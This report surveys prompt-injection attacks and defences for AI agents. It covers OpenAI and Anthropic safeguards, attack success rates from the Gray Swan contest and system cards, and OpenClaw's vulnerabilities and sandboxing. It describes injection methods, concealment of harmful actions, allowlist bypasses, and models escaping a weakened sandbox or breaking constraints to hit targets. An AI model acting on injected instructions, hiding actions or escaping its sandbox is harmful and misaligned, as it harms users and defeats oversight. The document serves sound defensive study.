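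### Closing the routes out

OpenAI has concentrated on stopping agents from leaking data. An injection can, for example, get an agent to load a web address that contains private data. The site's owner can then read the data in the server's logs, even if the agent never types anything into the page.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a list of trusted sites wasn't enough because many trusted sites can redirect a visitor elsewhere, and a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them. OpenAI instead checks whether the exact address already appears in an index of the public web, built by a crawler with no access to users' conversations. An address already in the index is unlikely to contain the user's secrets, so the agent can load it automatically. For any other address, either the agent looks for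 an alternative or the user sees a warning. Chrome applies a similar rule to addresses that its model writes.

This rule covers only leaks through the address, so the page may still contain false information or another injection. OpenAI calls its check Safe Url, and by March 2026 was applying it to page visits and bookmarks in Atlas and to searches in deep research. Apps that ChatGPT creates run in a sandbox that similarly prompts the user about unexpected attempts to communicate.

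OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced two further measures in February. The Elevated Risk label marks features whose risks the industry can't yet fully control. In Codex, for example, it appears on the setting that gives the agent network access, with an explanation of what could go wrong. OpenAI says it will remove a label once safeguards have improved enough. The label is in effect a clearer version of the warnings that browser agents launched with, since it doesn't restrict anything.

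OpenAI's Lockdown Mode limits ChatGPT's web browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads. OpenAI first offered it to organizations, then extended it to personal accounts in June 2026.

OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, describes gaps in the setting's protection. An injection can still reach the model through a stored page or an uploaded file and distort its answer. In company workspaces, administrators decide which connected apps stay on, and data may leak through any of them. The setting does not change network access in Codex, and it switches off another of OpenAI's agents, so it does little for people who want a safer agent.

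### What is on by default, and what does it cost?

| Protection | On by default? | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Training against injections | Yes, as part of the model | None that OpenAI found in its tests of GPT-5.6 |
| Anthropic's probe and action check | Yes, in most new Claude Code sessions and in Claude in Chrome | Some harmless actions blocked |
| Chrome's critic and site limits | Yes, built into the agent | Friction when a task needs an unexpected site |
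| OpenAI's check on web addresses | Yes | Warnings or detours for addresses not in the index |
| Logged-out browsing in Atlas | No, the user chose it | No tasks that need the user's accounts |
| Lockdown Mode | No | No agent mode, deep research, live browsing or file downloads |

The default protections mostly leave the product able to do its job. None of the companies has published how many ordinary tasks fail because of site limits or Lockdown Mode, so the lower rows describe the drawbacks of these protections but not how large they are.

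In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). It compared the problem to scams aimed at people, and aimed to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. Anthropic had called the problem "far from" solved a month earlier.

If some attacks will always get through, there is a good case for defences that hold even when the model is fooled. OpenAI itself made that case in March 2026 with the example of a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The company expects customers to deceive the worker sometimes, so it caps refunds instead of relying on perfect judgment. Willison (2026) welcomed Lockdown Mode because its limits are deterministic and don't depend on an AI system that an attacker could also subvert. He added that its existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined data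 thief, which seems right. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, defended the choice of default, saying that losing features is worthwhile for people at elevated risk but that the mode is "not meant for everyone".

Deterministic limits can also fail if the software that enforces them has a bug. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that the security company Check Point found that web-page previews in ChatGPT could open windows outside their sandbox, which let data escape despite Lockdown Mode. OpenAI fixed the bug on 18 September 2026, and Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* reports that the researchers' method no longer worked when they retried it. A bug like this is easier to fix than a model's susceptibility to persuasion, because developers can find and remove the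 faulty permission.

A limit stops only the harm it was built for. The agent that was supposed to set up an out-of-office reply instead sent a resignation letter to the user's CEO from the user's own email account. Checking web addresses wouldn't have stopped this, and neither would limiting which sites the agent could use, because it needed the email site to set up the reply. Logged-out browsing or Lockdown Mode would have prevented it, but then the agent couldn't have set up the reply either. When an agent has to send email, the remaining protection is a model that resists the injected instruction, a checker that detects an action the user didn't ask for, or a user who reads the confirmation.

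## Are newer models harder to hijack than older ones?

Newer models are usually harder to hijack than older ones, but not on every surface or at every release. So far, a model's maker has been a better guide to its resistance than its release date. Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. In its July 2026 tests, Opus 5 resisted prompt injection much better than Opus 4.8 in every setting. But Sonnet 5, a cheaper model released before Opus 5, did better than Opus 5 in the browser. In September, a stronger automated attacker succeeded in 91% of its attempts on Opus 5 in coding tasks.

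### Thirteen models in one contest

The broadest comparison between model makers comes from a three-week public contest on Gray Swan's website, with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time.

The contest had 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that use specialised tools for jobs such as shopping or finance, 15 with coding agents, and 8 with agents that control a screen. In each one, the agent was partway through an ordinary job and about to read text that an outsider could have written, such as an email or a comment in a code file. Contestants wrote that text, having seen the conversation so far and knowing exactly which harmful action they had to make the agent take. The agent then had one turn, in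 which it could make several tool calls.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the answer. In one such scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The attacker wants the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so that the user unknowingly misses the deadline.

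The success rates ran from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because of the concealment rule, these rates understate how often the agents obeyed the attacker. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time and hid it in about half of those cases. Opus 4.5 hid it in only about a quarter, which suggests it took the action in roughly 2% of attempts. But in other respects the contest was easier for attackers than real life, since few criminals can read an agent's conversation before they write to it.

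Neither age nor general ability explains the differences in attack success rates very well. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score around 85% on a hard science test, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8% of the time. Across all the models, the correlation between science scores and attack success was weak (−0.31) and could easily be due to chance. Within Anthropic's family, attacks succeeded less often against the more capable models, with rates of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

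A follow-up test better separates the effect of a model's age from that of its maker. The researchers ran 2,679 attacks that had each worked on at least one model against all 13 models in the contest and two others. Google's newer model was much harder to hijack than its older one, with 45% of the attacks succeeding against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. But only 2.5% succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which came out in the same month as Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison favours Gemini 3 Pro, because the pool included 44 attacks that had already beaten Opus 4.5 and none written for Gemini 3 Pro.

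The follow-up also showed that attacks that beat strong models often work on other models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on every other model between 44% and 81% of the time, whereas none of the attacks taken from Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker who beats the most resistant model therefore has an attack that works on most of the others. A new model can also look very secure if its testers use attacks taken from a weak one.

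Opus 4.5 had the best score in the contest, but contestants still beat it in 13 of 37 scenarios, and they kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate. Outside the contest, the planted document that made Claude Cowork leak files in January 2026 worked on Opus 4.5 as well as on the smaller Haiku, according to VentureBeat.

### Anthropic's results from release to release

The contest compared different makers at one point in time, while Anthropic's system cards cover one maker's models over time, though Anthropic and Gray Swan kept changing the tests. The July figures below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and the September figures from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. Most of the earlier figures are second-hand. The Decoder reported the Opus 4.5 result, *When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026) relayed the Opus 4.6 results, and *Prompt Injection Robustness*,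 a digest of Anthropic's card, gives the Mythos Preview result.

Fable and Mythos are two versions of the same model. Fable, the version on general sale, has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. All the July and September figures are for models with extended thinking, meaning they reason at length before they act.

| Surface and test | Card | What the rate counts | Without injection safeguards | With them |
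|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks, Gray Swan | Nov 2025 | Success within 100 attempts | Opus 4.5: 63% | – |
| Mixed tasks, ART benchmark | Spring 2026 | Success within 100 attempts | Mythos Preview: 4.8%; Opus 4.7: 5–6% | – |
| Mixed tasks, new benchmark, 28 scenarios | July 2026 | Success within 15 attempts | Opus 4.8: 5.5%; Mythos 5: 2.6%; Sonnet 5: 5.9%; Opus 5: 2.0% | – |
| Mixed tasks, same benchmark, 37 scenarios | Sept 2026 | Success within 15 attempts | Fable 5: 6.5%; Opus 5: 4.8%; Fable 5.1: 1.0% | – |
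| Coding, 40 scenarios | July 2026 | Each of 200 attempts | Opus 4.8: 7.03%; Mythos 5: 0.45%; Sonnet 5: 0.31%; Opus 5: 0.56% | Opus 4.8: 2.09%; Mythos 5: 0.41%; Sonnet 5: 0.09%; Opus 5: 0.18% |
| Coding, same attacker, older models may step in | Sept 2026 | Each of 200 attempts | Fable 5: 9.70%; Sonnet 5: 0.3%; Opus 5: 2.68%; Fable 5.1: 9.26% | Fable 5: 2.42%; Sonnet 5: 0.09%; Opus 5: 0.39%; Fable 5.1: 2.05% |
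| Coding, stronger attacker | Sept 2026 | Each of 200 attempts | Fable 5: 86.87%; Sonnet 5: 19.47%; Opus 5: 90.93%; Fable 5.1: 56.87% | Fable 5: 34.09%; Sonnet 5: 15.76%; Opus 5: 18.21%; Fable 5.1: 12.80% |
| Desktop control | Feb 2026 | Success within 200 attempts | Opus 4.6: 78.6% | Opus 4.6: 57.1% |
| Desktop control, 14 scenarios | July 2026 | Each of 200 attempts | Opus 4.8: 7.14%; Mythos 5: 0.82%; Sonnet 5: 2.25%; Opus 5: 0.54% | Opus 4.8: 5.11%; Mythos 5: 0.46%; Sonnet 5: 1.46%; Opus 5: 0.25% |
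| Desktop control, older models may step in | Sept 2026 | Each of 200 attempts | Fable 5: 2.50%; Sonnet 5: 2.25%; Opus 5: 0.18%; Fable 5.1: 0.07% | Fable 5: 1.93%; Sonnet 5: 1.46%; Opus 5: 0.18%; Fable 5.1: 0.07% |
| Browser, 129 scenarios | July 2026 | Each of 10 attempts | Opus 4.8: 31.5%; Mythos 5: 29.7%; Sonnet 5: 0.93%; Opus 5: 3.70% | Opus 4.8: 0.08%; others: 0% |
| Browser, 110 scenarios, older models may step in | Sept 2026 | Each of 10 attempts | Fable 5: 6.04%; Sonnet 5: 0.28%; Opus 5: 2.09%; Fable 5.1: 2.64% | Fable 5: 0.09%; others: 0% |

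The safeguards in the coding rows and the July and September desktop rows are the probes that scan what an agent reads. The safeguard in the browser rows is auto mode, which adds a check on the agent's actions.

Figures are best compared within a cell, because those from different rows often aren't comparable, even when the rows look alike. Opus 5's rate on the new Gray Swan benchmark rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, although the model was the same. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports, and Gray Swan had begun testing the model with its cybersecurity and biology safeguards switched on. Fable 5.1's rate on the September test was 1.0%, almost four-fifths lower than Opus 5's. Comparing it with Opus 5's July figure would wrongly suggest that the rate had only halved.

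Gray Swan also found a mistake in its earlier coding and desktop tests. Runs labelled "without thinking" for the Claude 5 models had used thinking, because a default setting had changed. The correction raised the desktop figure for Opus 5 without thinking from 0.39% in July to 3.57%, and the number of scenarios in which attackers succeeded from one to four. Thinking apparently protects Opus 5 on the desktop, an effect the mislabelling had hidden.

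Thinking lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding, but in the browser the rate was higher with thinking (31.5%) than without it (17.8%). A user who changes the effort setting may also make the agent more or less secure, depending on the task.

### Big gains, unevenly spread

The best evidence of progress is the July comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Both models were given the same four tests, reported in the same card, and Opus 5 did better on all of them. With thinking on, its attack success rates in coding, desktop control and the browser were each roughly a tenth of Opus 4.8's or less.

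Part of this improvement reversed a decline in desktop security with Opus 4.8. Attackers beat Opus 4.8 in 7 of the 14 desktop scenarios, but beat the older Opus 4.7 and the newer Opus 5 in only one each. On the desktop, Opus 5 therefore improved much less over Opus 4.7 than over Opus 4.8.

Mythos 5 was among the hardest models to hijack in coding and set what was then the record on a Gray Swan benchmark, according to Anthropic. Its scores on coding and desktop safety tests fell between those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, apparently putting it behind its predecessor. Its coding score alone would not have warned a buyer about its weakness in the browser, where 29.7% of hijacking attempts succeeded, barely fewer than against Opus 4.8.

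In July, Sonnet 5, which came out before Opus 5, did better than Opus 5 in the browser and slightly better in coding, but worse on the desktop and on the Gray Swan benchmark. The browser gap is smaller when counted by scenario. Of the 129 scenarios, attackers succeeded in 9 against Sonnet 5, with a total of 12 successes, and in 11 against Opus 5, with about 48. The difference is mostly in how often a successful attack worked again. In the scenarios where attackers succeeded against Opus 5, their attacks worked about four times in ten, while most of Sonnet 5's failures were close to one-offs.

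The later releases continue the trend. Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's October model for quick, cheap tasks, is the most resistant Haiku so far. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that it roughly matched Anthropic's top models against adaptive attackers in coding and desktop control. Haiku 5.5 was weaker than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly in tasks where the agent controls a screen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from late September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

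### A stronger attacker changes the picture

In coding, low attack success rates have tended to last only until a stronger attacker was used. Vachhani relays a rate of 0% for Opus 4.6 in February. An improved version of Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, then succeeded in 7% of attempts against Opus 4.8. By July, that version succeeded in only 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained another version for longer and on more varied attacks. In September, it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5, and at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

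Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios it later used for the test and gave it 200 attempts at each, so the 91% figure is not the chance that an ordinary planted instruction will hijack Opus 5. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive setting but a useful stress test, and plans to make it the main coding benchmark. The result shows that the July score of 0.56% mostly reflected the attacker used in that test.

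The new attacker also changed the ranking. Fable 5 looked easier to hijack than Opus 5 with the old attacker, but slightly harder with the new one. Without safeguards, Sonnet 5 had the lowest hijack rate in both tests, at 19.47% in the harder one. The order changed again when Anthropic turned on its probes, and Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate, at 12.80%. The probes cut Opus 5's rate from 90.93% to 18.21%, but Sonnet 5's only to 15.76%. Perhaps the attacks that worked on Sonnet 5 were also the hardest for the probes to detect.

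### When an older model answers

Fable 5.1 is newer than Opus 5 and beat it on the Gray Swan benchmark, but in the coding test the older Shade attacker succeeded more than three times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Opus 5. This is because Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the responses in Fable 5.1's test. When Fable 5.1's safeguards detect a risky cybersecurity request, the product passes the request to Opus 4.8, and many of the coding scenarios set off those safeguards. Fable 5.1 answered the remaining 369 requests itself, and no attack on those succeeded.

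Against the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests in place of Fable 5.1, and every successful attack came in those requests. This implies that almost nine in ten attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests directly, and again no attack on it succeeded.

These zeros are impressive, but Fable 5.1 may have faced easier attacks, because the safeguards send whatever looks most dangerous to Opus 4.8. The fairest test would turn off this switching and give both models the same attacks. Anthropic didn't do that because it now requires external tests to run with the safeguards on.

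The browser test shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Older models took over in about 16% of Fable 5.1's attempts, but those attempts included 21 of the 29 successful attacks. That works out to a success rate of about 12% when an older model had taken over and just under 1% when none had.

On the Gray Swan benchmark, by contrast, the switching made almost no difference. Attack success was 0.06% when the older model, Opus 4.8, answered and 0.07% when Fable 5.1 did. The benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and Opus 4.8 already resisted such sets fairly well. It is more vulnerable to an attacker trained on the test.

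This matters to users because a safeguard against helping with hacking can increase the risk of hijacking. Anthropic says it is working on how the different safeguards interact. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% from Fable 5.1 to the newest version, Fable 5.2, in early testing. Opus 4.8, which is easily hijacked, still answers the requests that Fable 5.2 blocks. If the mix of work stays the same, users of Fable 5.2 should encounter Opus 4.8 less than half as often as users of Fable 5.1 did, even if Fable 5.2 itself is no harder to hijack.

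### What zero successes in 129 scenarios means

In the July result that got the most attention, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode on in any of the 129 browser scenarios, at ten attempts each. The Decoder reported this as near immunity to prompt injection in Anthropic's own software.

Opus 5's score of zero with safeguards is good evidence that the safeguards work, but weak evidence that the model itself is hard to hijack. Auto mode also cut the rate of successful attacks from 29.7% to zero for Mythos 5 and from 31.5% to 0.08% for Opus 4.8, so almost any model would have scored close to zero with it. The right figure for comparing models is Opus 5's 3.70% without safeguards, although Anthropic points out that nobody can run Cowork that way because its probes are always on.

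Zero failures in 129 scenarios would also be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios, at 95% confidence, if the scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent meets. Making ten attempts per scenario doesn't lower this limit much, because attempts in one scenario resemble each other. The scenarios weren't a random sample, because Anthropic picked environments in which the agent was certain to see the attack. This makes the test harder than ordinary browsing, where most pages contain no attack.

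The bigger gap concerns attackers who adapt to the safeguards. Anthropic's July card describes the browser test as adaptive. The September card is more specific about its own version: testers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then applied them to newer models. An attacker who could watch auto mode block one attempt after another, and revise each one, might do better. The coding results are a reason to take this seriously, since a stronger attacker there turned a rate below 1% into one above 90%. (That test used only the probes, so it doesn't show how auto mode would have done.)

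By September the record was no longer perfect, because one attack in 1,100 had got past auto mode. It succeeded in a session with Fable 5, after the product had switched to Opus 4.8. Anthropic checked all the successful browser attacks by hand and judged the scenarios low in severity.

### Claude Code against Codex

Anthropic also paid the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare its models directly with OpenAI's. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each in Claude Code and Codex. A successful attack would cause irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. Anthropic reported in August that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 42 (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode.

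The results with no reviewer are more useful for comparing the models. With all of Codex's restrictions off, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Against the Claude models in bypass mode, an average of 0.09% succeeded, or about two attempts in 2,160. OpenAI's reviewer stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would have worked, and Anthropic's had almost none to stop. For this set of attacks, most of the difference between the products came from the models.

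It is less clear how much to trust that difference. Trajectory Labs kept its scenarios from Anthropic, and it ran GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest level of reasoning and the Claude models at a lower one. If those choices favored either company, they favored OpenAI. But Anthropic commissioned the test and published it in a post promoting auto mode, where a less flattering result might not have appeared.

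Trajectory Labs had also optimized the attacks against Opus 4.7. This could make the newer Claude models look less secure, if they share its weaknesses, or more secure, if Anthropic had since trained them on similar attacks. It almost certainly makes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol look more secure than attacks built for that model would. Some of the attacks still worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is unsurprising because attacks developed on a resistant Claude model in the Gray Swan contest worked widely on other makers' models.

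Two more details limit what the test shows about the products people use. Both agents used the same simple browser connection, which Trajectory Labs wrote, so the test did not include the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledged that the new version could change the results.

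### OpenAI's and Google's models over time

OpenAI made little progress on the Gray Swan benchmark between two recent releases. Attackers beat GPT-5.5 within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time. This is a little surprising, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red, its strongest automated attacker at the time. The training clearly worked against GPT-Red's own direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the maker's rules. Only about 0.05% of those succeeded, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

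OpenAI's own figures for indirect injection are higher, at 3.77% for Sol (the most capable version of GPT-5.6), 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Sol's figure is close to the 3.1% that Gray Swan measured with a single attempt. But the two tests rank the three versions in opposite orders. In Gray Swan's test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time against Luna, 30.4% against Terra and 20.0% against Sol. Both rankings may be correct for the attacks tested, but a company looking for the safest version would choose Luna based on OpenAI's results and Sol based on Gray Swan's.

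Google's models have improved on outside tests. Attacks succeeded less often against Gemini 3 Pro than against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Later, on the September version of the Gray Swan benchmark, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant model from any company other than Anthropic. Attackers beat it within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time, compared with 24% to 53% for most of the other non-Anthropic models. These results don't form a single trend because the first comparison used a different set of attacks and counted single attempts.

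Anthropic's September comparison excludes any model that contestants had attacked in Gray Swan's recent contests, because attacks written for a model are more likely to beat it. This gives a fairer comparison of the remaining models, but it also leaves gaps in the series where older models were removed.

None of these comparisons includes GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so they can't show whether OpenAI or Google has caught up. Anthropic's September card doesn't include even the earlier GPT-6 Astra, because it came out two days before OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Results from the companies' own tests are hard to compare because each company uses its own scenarios and attackers. A useful comparison would run one set of attacks, including some written for each company's models, against the old and new models of all three.

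### Breaking rules without an attacker

A model that resists hijacking may still break rules when no attacker has planted instructions. ODCV-Bench tests for this by giving an agent a job with a performance target and some constraints, then checking whether it violates the constraints to reach the target. Across nine pairs of an older model and its successor, the successor did better in five and worse in four. This near-even split gives no sign that newer models in general keep to their constraints better.

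Anthropic's recent models show a clearer trend on a related test. The company put them in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they couldn't complete without escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion more often than earlier Claude models that it was being tested, so it is harder to know how it would act in real work.

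A model can also get better at resisting instructions injected by third parties without getting better at refusing malicious requests from its user. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on the injection tests, but Anthropic found that it refused users' malicious requests in coding and desktop tasks less often than any other model in the comparison.

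## Does updating the software around a model make the agent safer?

Updates clearly protect an agent against ordinary software flaws, but there is much less evidence that they stop it from following planted instructions. OpenClaw, a personal agent, is good to study because its code and release notes are public and users choose which model runs in it. During 2026 its developers closed a flaw that let a website take over the agent, and added allowlists, containers and warnings around outside content. By default, it still runs commands without a sandbox or permission prompts. When researchers ran the same tests on two versions of OpenClaw with the same two models, one model did slightly better after the update and the other did not.

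### Why the model has to stay the same

Like ChatGPT's July release, some OpenClaw releases change the default model along with the software, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the two. *npm openclaw 2026.4.24-beta.1*, NewReleases' copy of the project's April release notes, lists new meeting and browser features and a change of default model to DeepSeek V4 Flash for people setting up OpenClaw. In August, OpenClaw 2.0 rebuilt much of the software and set new OpenAI installations to run on GPT-5.6, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenClaw 2.0 Released As The Open-Source AI Assistant's Biggest Update Yet* (2026).

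Most studies of OpenClaw keep the software fixed and change the model. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tested it on 205 cases with both GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi-K2.5. The number of attack categories with a higher success rate was greater with Kimi than with GPT-5.4 mini. In *ClawTrap*, Zhao and Cui (2026) altered web pages in transit to the agent and found that weaker models were more likely to trust the altered pages. Measuring the effect of an update requires testing two versions of the software with the same model.

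### OpenClaw's security history in 2026

OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, runs on the user's computer and connects the model to chat apps, files and tools. The project launched in November 2025 and began tightening access within weeks. NewReleases' *github openclaw/openclaw v2026.1.8* shows that the project locked down direct messages by default in its January version and urged users to update as soon as possible. The agent now reads a stranger's messages only after the user approves that person.

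The best-known flaw, CVE-2026-25253, came to light later that month. OpenClaw's control page accepted a server address from a web link without checking it, and sent that server the token that unlocks the gateway. The Hacker News (2026) gives its severity as 8.8 out of 10 and reports that the developers fixed it in version 2026.1.29, released on 30 January. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* credits the security company DepthFirst with the discovery and dates the first public disclosure to 3 February, after the patch.

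One click on a malicious link was enough to give an attacker control of the agent. According to GitLab's copy of the advisory, the attacker could then change the sandbox and tool settings and run code. Accepting connections only from the same computer didn't prevent the attack, because the victim's own browser made the connection. According to GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, the flaw affected every installation whose user had logged in to the control page.

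Attackers could exploit this flaw without fooling a model, so a model that was harder to fool would have made no difference. Installing the software update closed the flaw completely. The flaw also shows that a sandbox gives little protection if an attacker can reach the settings that turn it off.

In February the developers strengthened the markers around web content. NewReleases' *github openclaw/openclaw v2026.2.12* shows that they treated all browser and web content as untrusted by default. OpenClaw wraps this content in labels that mark it as external. It also removes strings that some self-hosted models could mistake for the start of a new user or system message. The removal is deterministic, but the labels work only if the model takes them into account.

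OpenClaw also added containers early, and they had flaws too. One advisory in GitLab's OpenClaw list describes unsafe container settings that could let code escape the sandbox or expose the host's data. Later in February, OpenClaw began blocking a setting that let a sandbox share another container's network, according to NewReleases' *npm openclaw 2026.2.24*. GCVE lists another sandbox escape in versions before 2026.3.31. The containers were still worth adding, because an agent without a sandbox runs directly on the host.

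Harmful add-ons have been harder to deal with. OpenClaw users can install skills, which are instructions and scripts for particular jobs, and plugins, which run as part of the gateway itself. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports that VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, was scanning skills by February. But according to OpenClaw's security manual in July, the product does not itself block dangerous code when a user installs or updates a plugin. The manual lists an old option for forcing an unsafe installation that no longer has any effect, so presumably an earlier version had a block and the developers removed it. Operators can supply their own check, though few home users are likely to write one.

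OpenClaw 2.0 added more protections at the end of August. According to TechSpot, it keeps credentials that the agent requests out of the chat history and the model's input, shows where a plugin came from before installation, and cancels standing approval for an automated task if the task's behaviour changes. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* that setup now also requires authentication before putting OpenClaw on a network.

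The same release let several people share a live session. OpenClaw's developers warn that the controls on what each person may do in a shared session are not a security boundary. The browser app also stores part of the conversation unencrypted on the user's computer so that it can start faster. An update that fixes old weaknesses can therefore create new security risks.

### What a default installation has now

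The table below combines the security manual, as it stood in July 2026, with OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, a documentation page from September.

| Protection | In a default installation |
|---|---|
| Direct messages from strangers | Blocked until the user approves the sender |
| Connections to the gateway | Only from the same computer, with authentication |
| Labels on outside content | On |
| Agent's browser access to private network addresses | Blocked |
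| Permission prompts for shell commands | Off |
| Sandbox for shell commands | Off |
| Blocking of dangerous code in new plugins | None built in |

The default settings restrict who can contact the agent much more tightly than they restrict what it can do. This suits OpenClaw's stated assumption of one trusted operator, but that operator may still ask the agent to read a web page or an email from someone else. If the page or email contains an injection and the model follows it, the resulting command runs on the user's computer with no further check.

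OpenClaw's manual recommends deciding first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and relying on the model last, on the assumption that an attacker can manipulate it. But when the sandbox and prompts are off, the user's protection from a planted command comes mostly from the model. This is probably why the manual also advises using the newest and strongest model available for any agent with tools.

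The sandbox is fairly strict once a user turns it on. The standard container has no network access, can't change its own system files and runs without administrator rights. Individual commands can't opt out of the sandbox, although the user can approve a separate mode that runs them outside it. One setting sandboxes group chats but leaves the user's main session on the host, and the gateway always runs outside the sandbox.

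### IBM's tests of two other agents

Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research investigated whether agents had become more secure since 2025, when they ran penetration tests (authorized attacks meant to find weaknesses) on two proprietary agent products. In February 2026, they reviewed OpenClaw's code and design.

The first product helped developers fix bugs reported on GitHub. Anyone could write a report, and the agent started work on it when the repository's owner tagged it. The product's developers told the testers that an owner who applied the tag was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But GitHub doesn't display all of the text in a report, and the agent also read the hidden parts, so even a careful owner could approve an instruction they couldn't see.

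The second safeguard was a pair of lists, one of permitted shell commands and one of forbidden ones. Some permitted commands can start other programs, so the testers could run whatever they wanted without using a forbidden command. The software also skipped the forbidden list if a command matched the permitted one. Matching text is a poor way to control a shell because the same characters can have very different effects depending on what surrounds them.

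The developers had also assumed their cloud systems were secure because those systems already hosted other applications. The agent's container could connect to outside servers and to internal storage that held copies of other customers' repositories. Monitoring didn't flag the attack because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

The second product let customers build their own agents. It ran their Python code in a container with unrestricted outgoing connections and few limits on system calls, and files could remain from one session to the next. In one test, the model identified code as possibly unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging feature also let users run code without involving the model, bypassing any protection it might have offered.

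The IBM researchers found many more layers of protection in OpenClaw, including allowlists at several levels, containers, skill scanning and an automatic audit of the settings. The developers had also advertised formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that parts of the design behave as specified, but had since taken down the repository containing it. So many rules overlapped that the researchers expected users to make mistakes the audit wouldn't catch, because a rule can be valid and still not do what the user intended.

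They were most concerned that the main session ran outside the sandbox with the user's own privileges. In theory, an injection could get the agent to edit its own settings or code and disable its protections one by one. Eykholt and colleagues distinguish this from CVE-2026-25253, a bug that a patch could remove. The product is meant to act as the user, so only a change to its design or defaults would limit its power to do so.

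OpenClaw had more defences in 2026 than the two proprietary products had in 2025, but this doesn't establish a trend. The three products do different jobs, and different teams built them. Two ran on company servers, while OpenClaw runs on personal computers. The researchers also attacked the first two products but mainly analysed OpenClaw's architecture. OpenClaw might have had more defences than the others even if all three had been tested on the same day. To show improvement, IBM would need to repeat its tests on the two original products, preferably with the same models.

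### ASEval's comparison of two OpenClaw versions

*ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for OpenClaw. Each risk test starts as an ordinary conversation in which a user asks the agent to do several related jobs in a realistic set of files. A language model then adds something dangerous to the conversation, the files or the output of a tool. There are 1,512 risk tests, plus 742 harmless conversations to check that the agents can do the work.

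About half of the risk tests (786) use older injection techniques designed for chatbots. The other 726 exploit what agents can do. Some split a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps, some hide instructions in a skill or a saved memory, and others bury a dangerous request among reasonable ones. Claude Opus 4.5 judges each run by what the agent did as well as what it wrote. A person also labelled 200 of the runs, and the model's verdict on whether the harm had occurred differed from the person's in seven.

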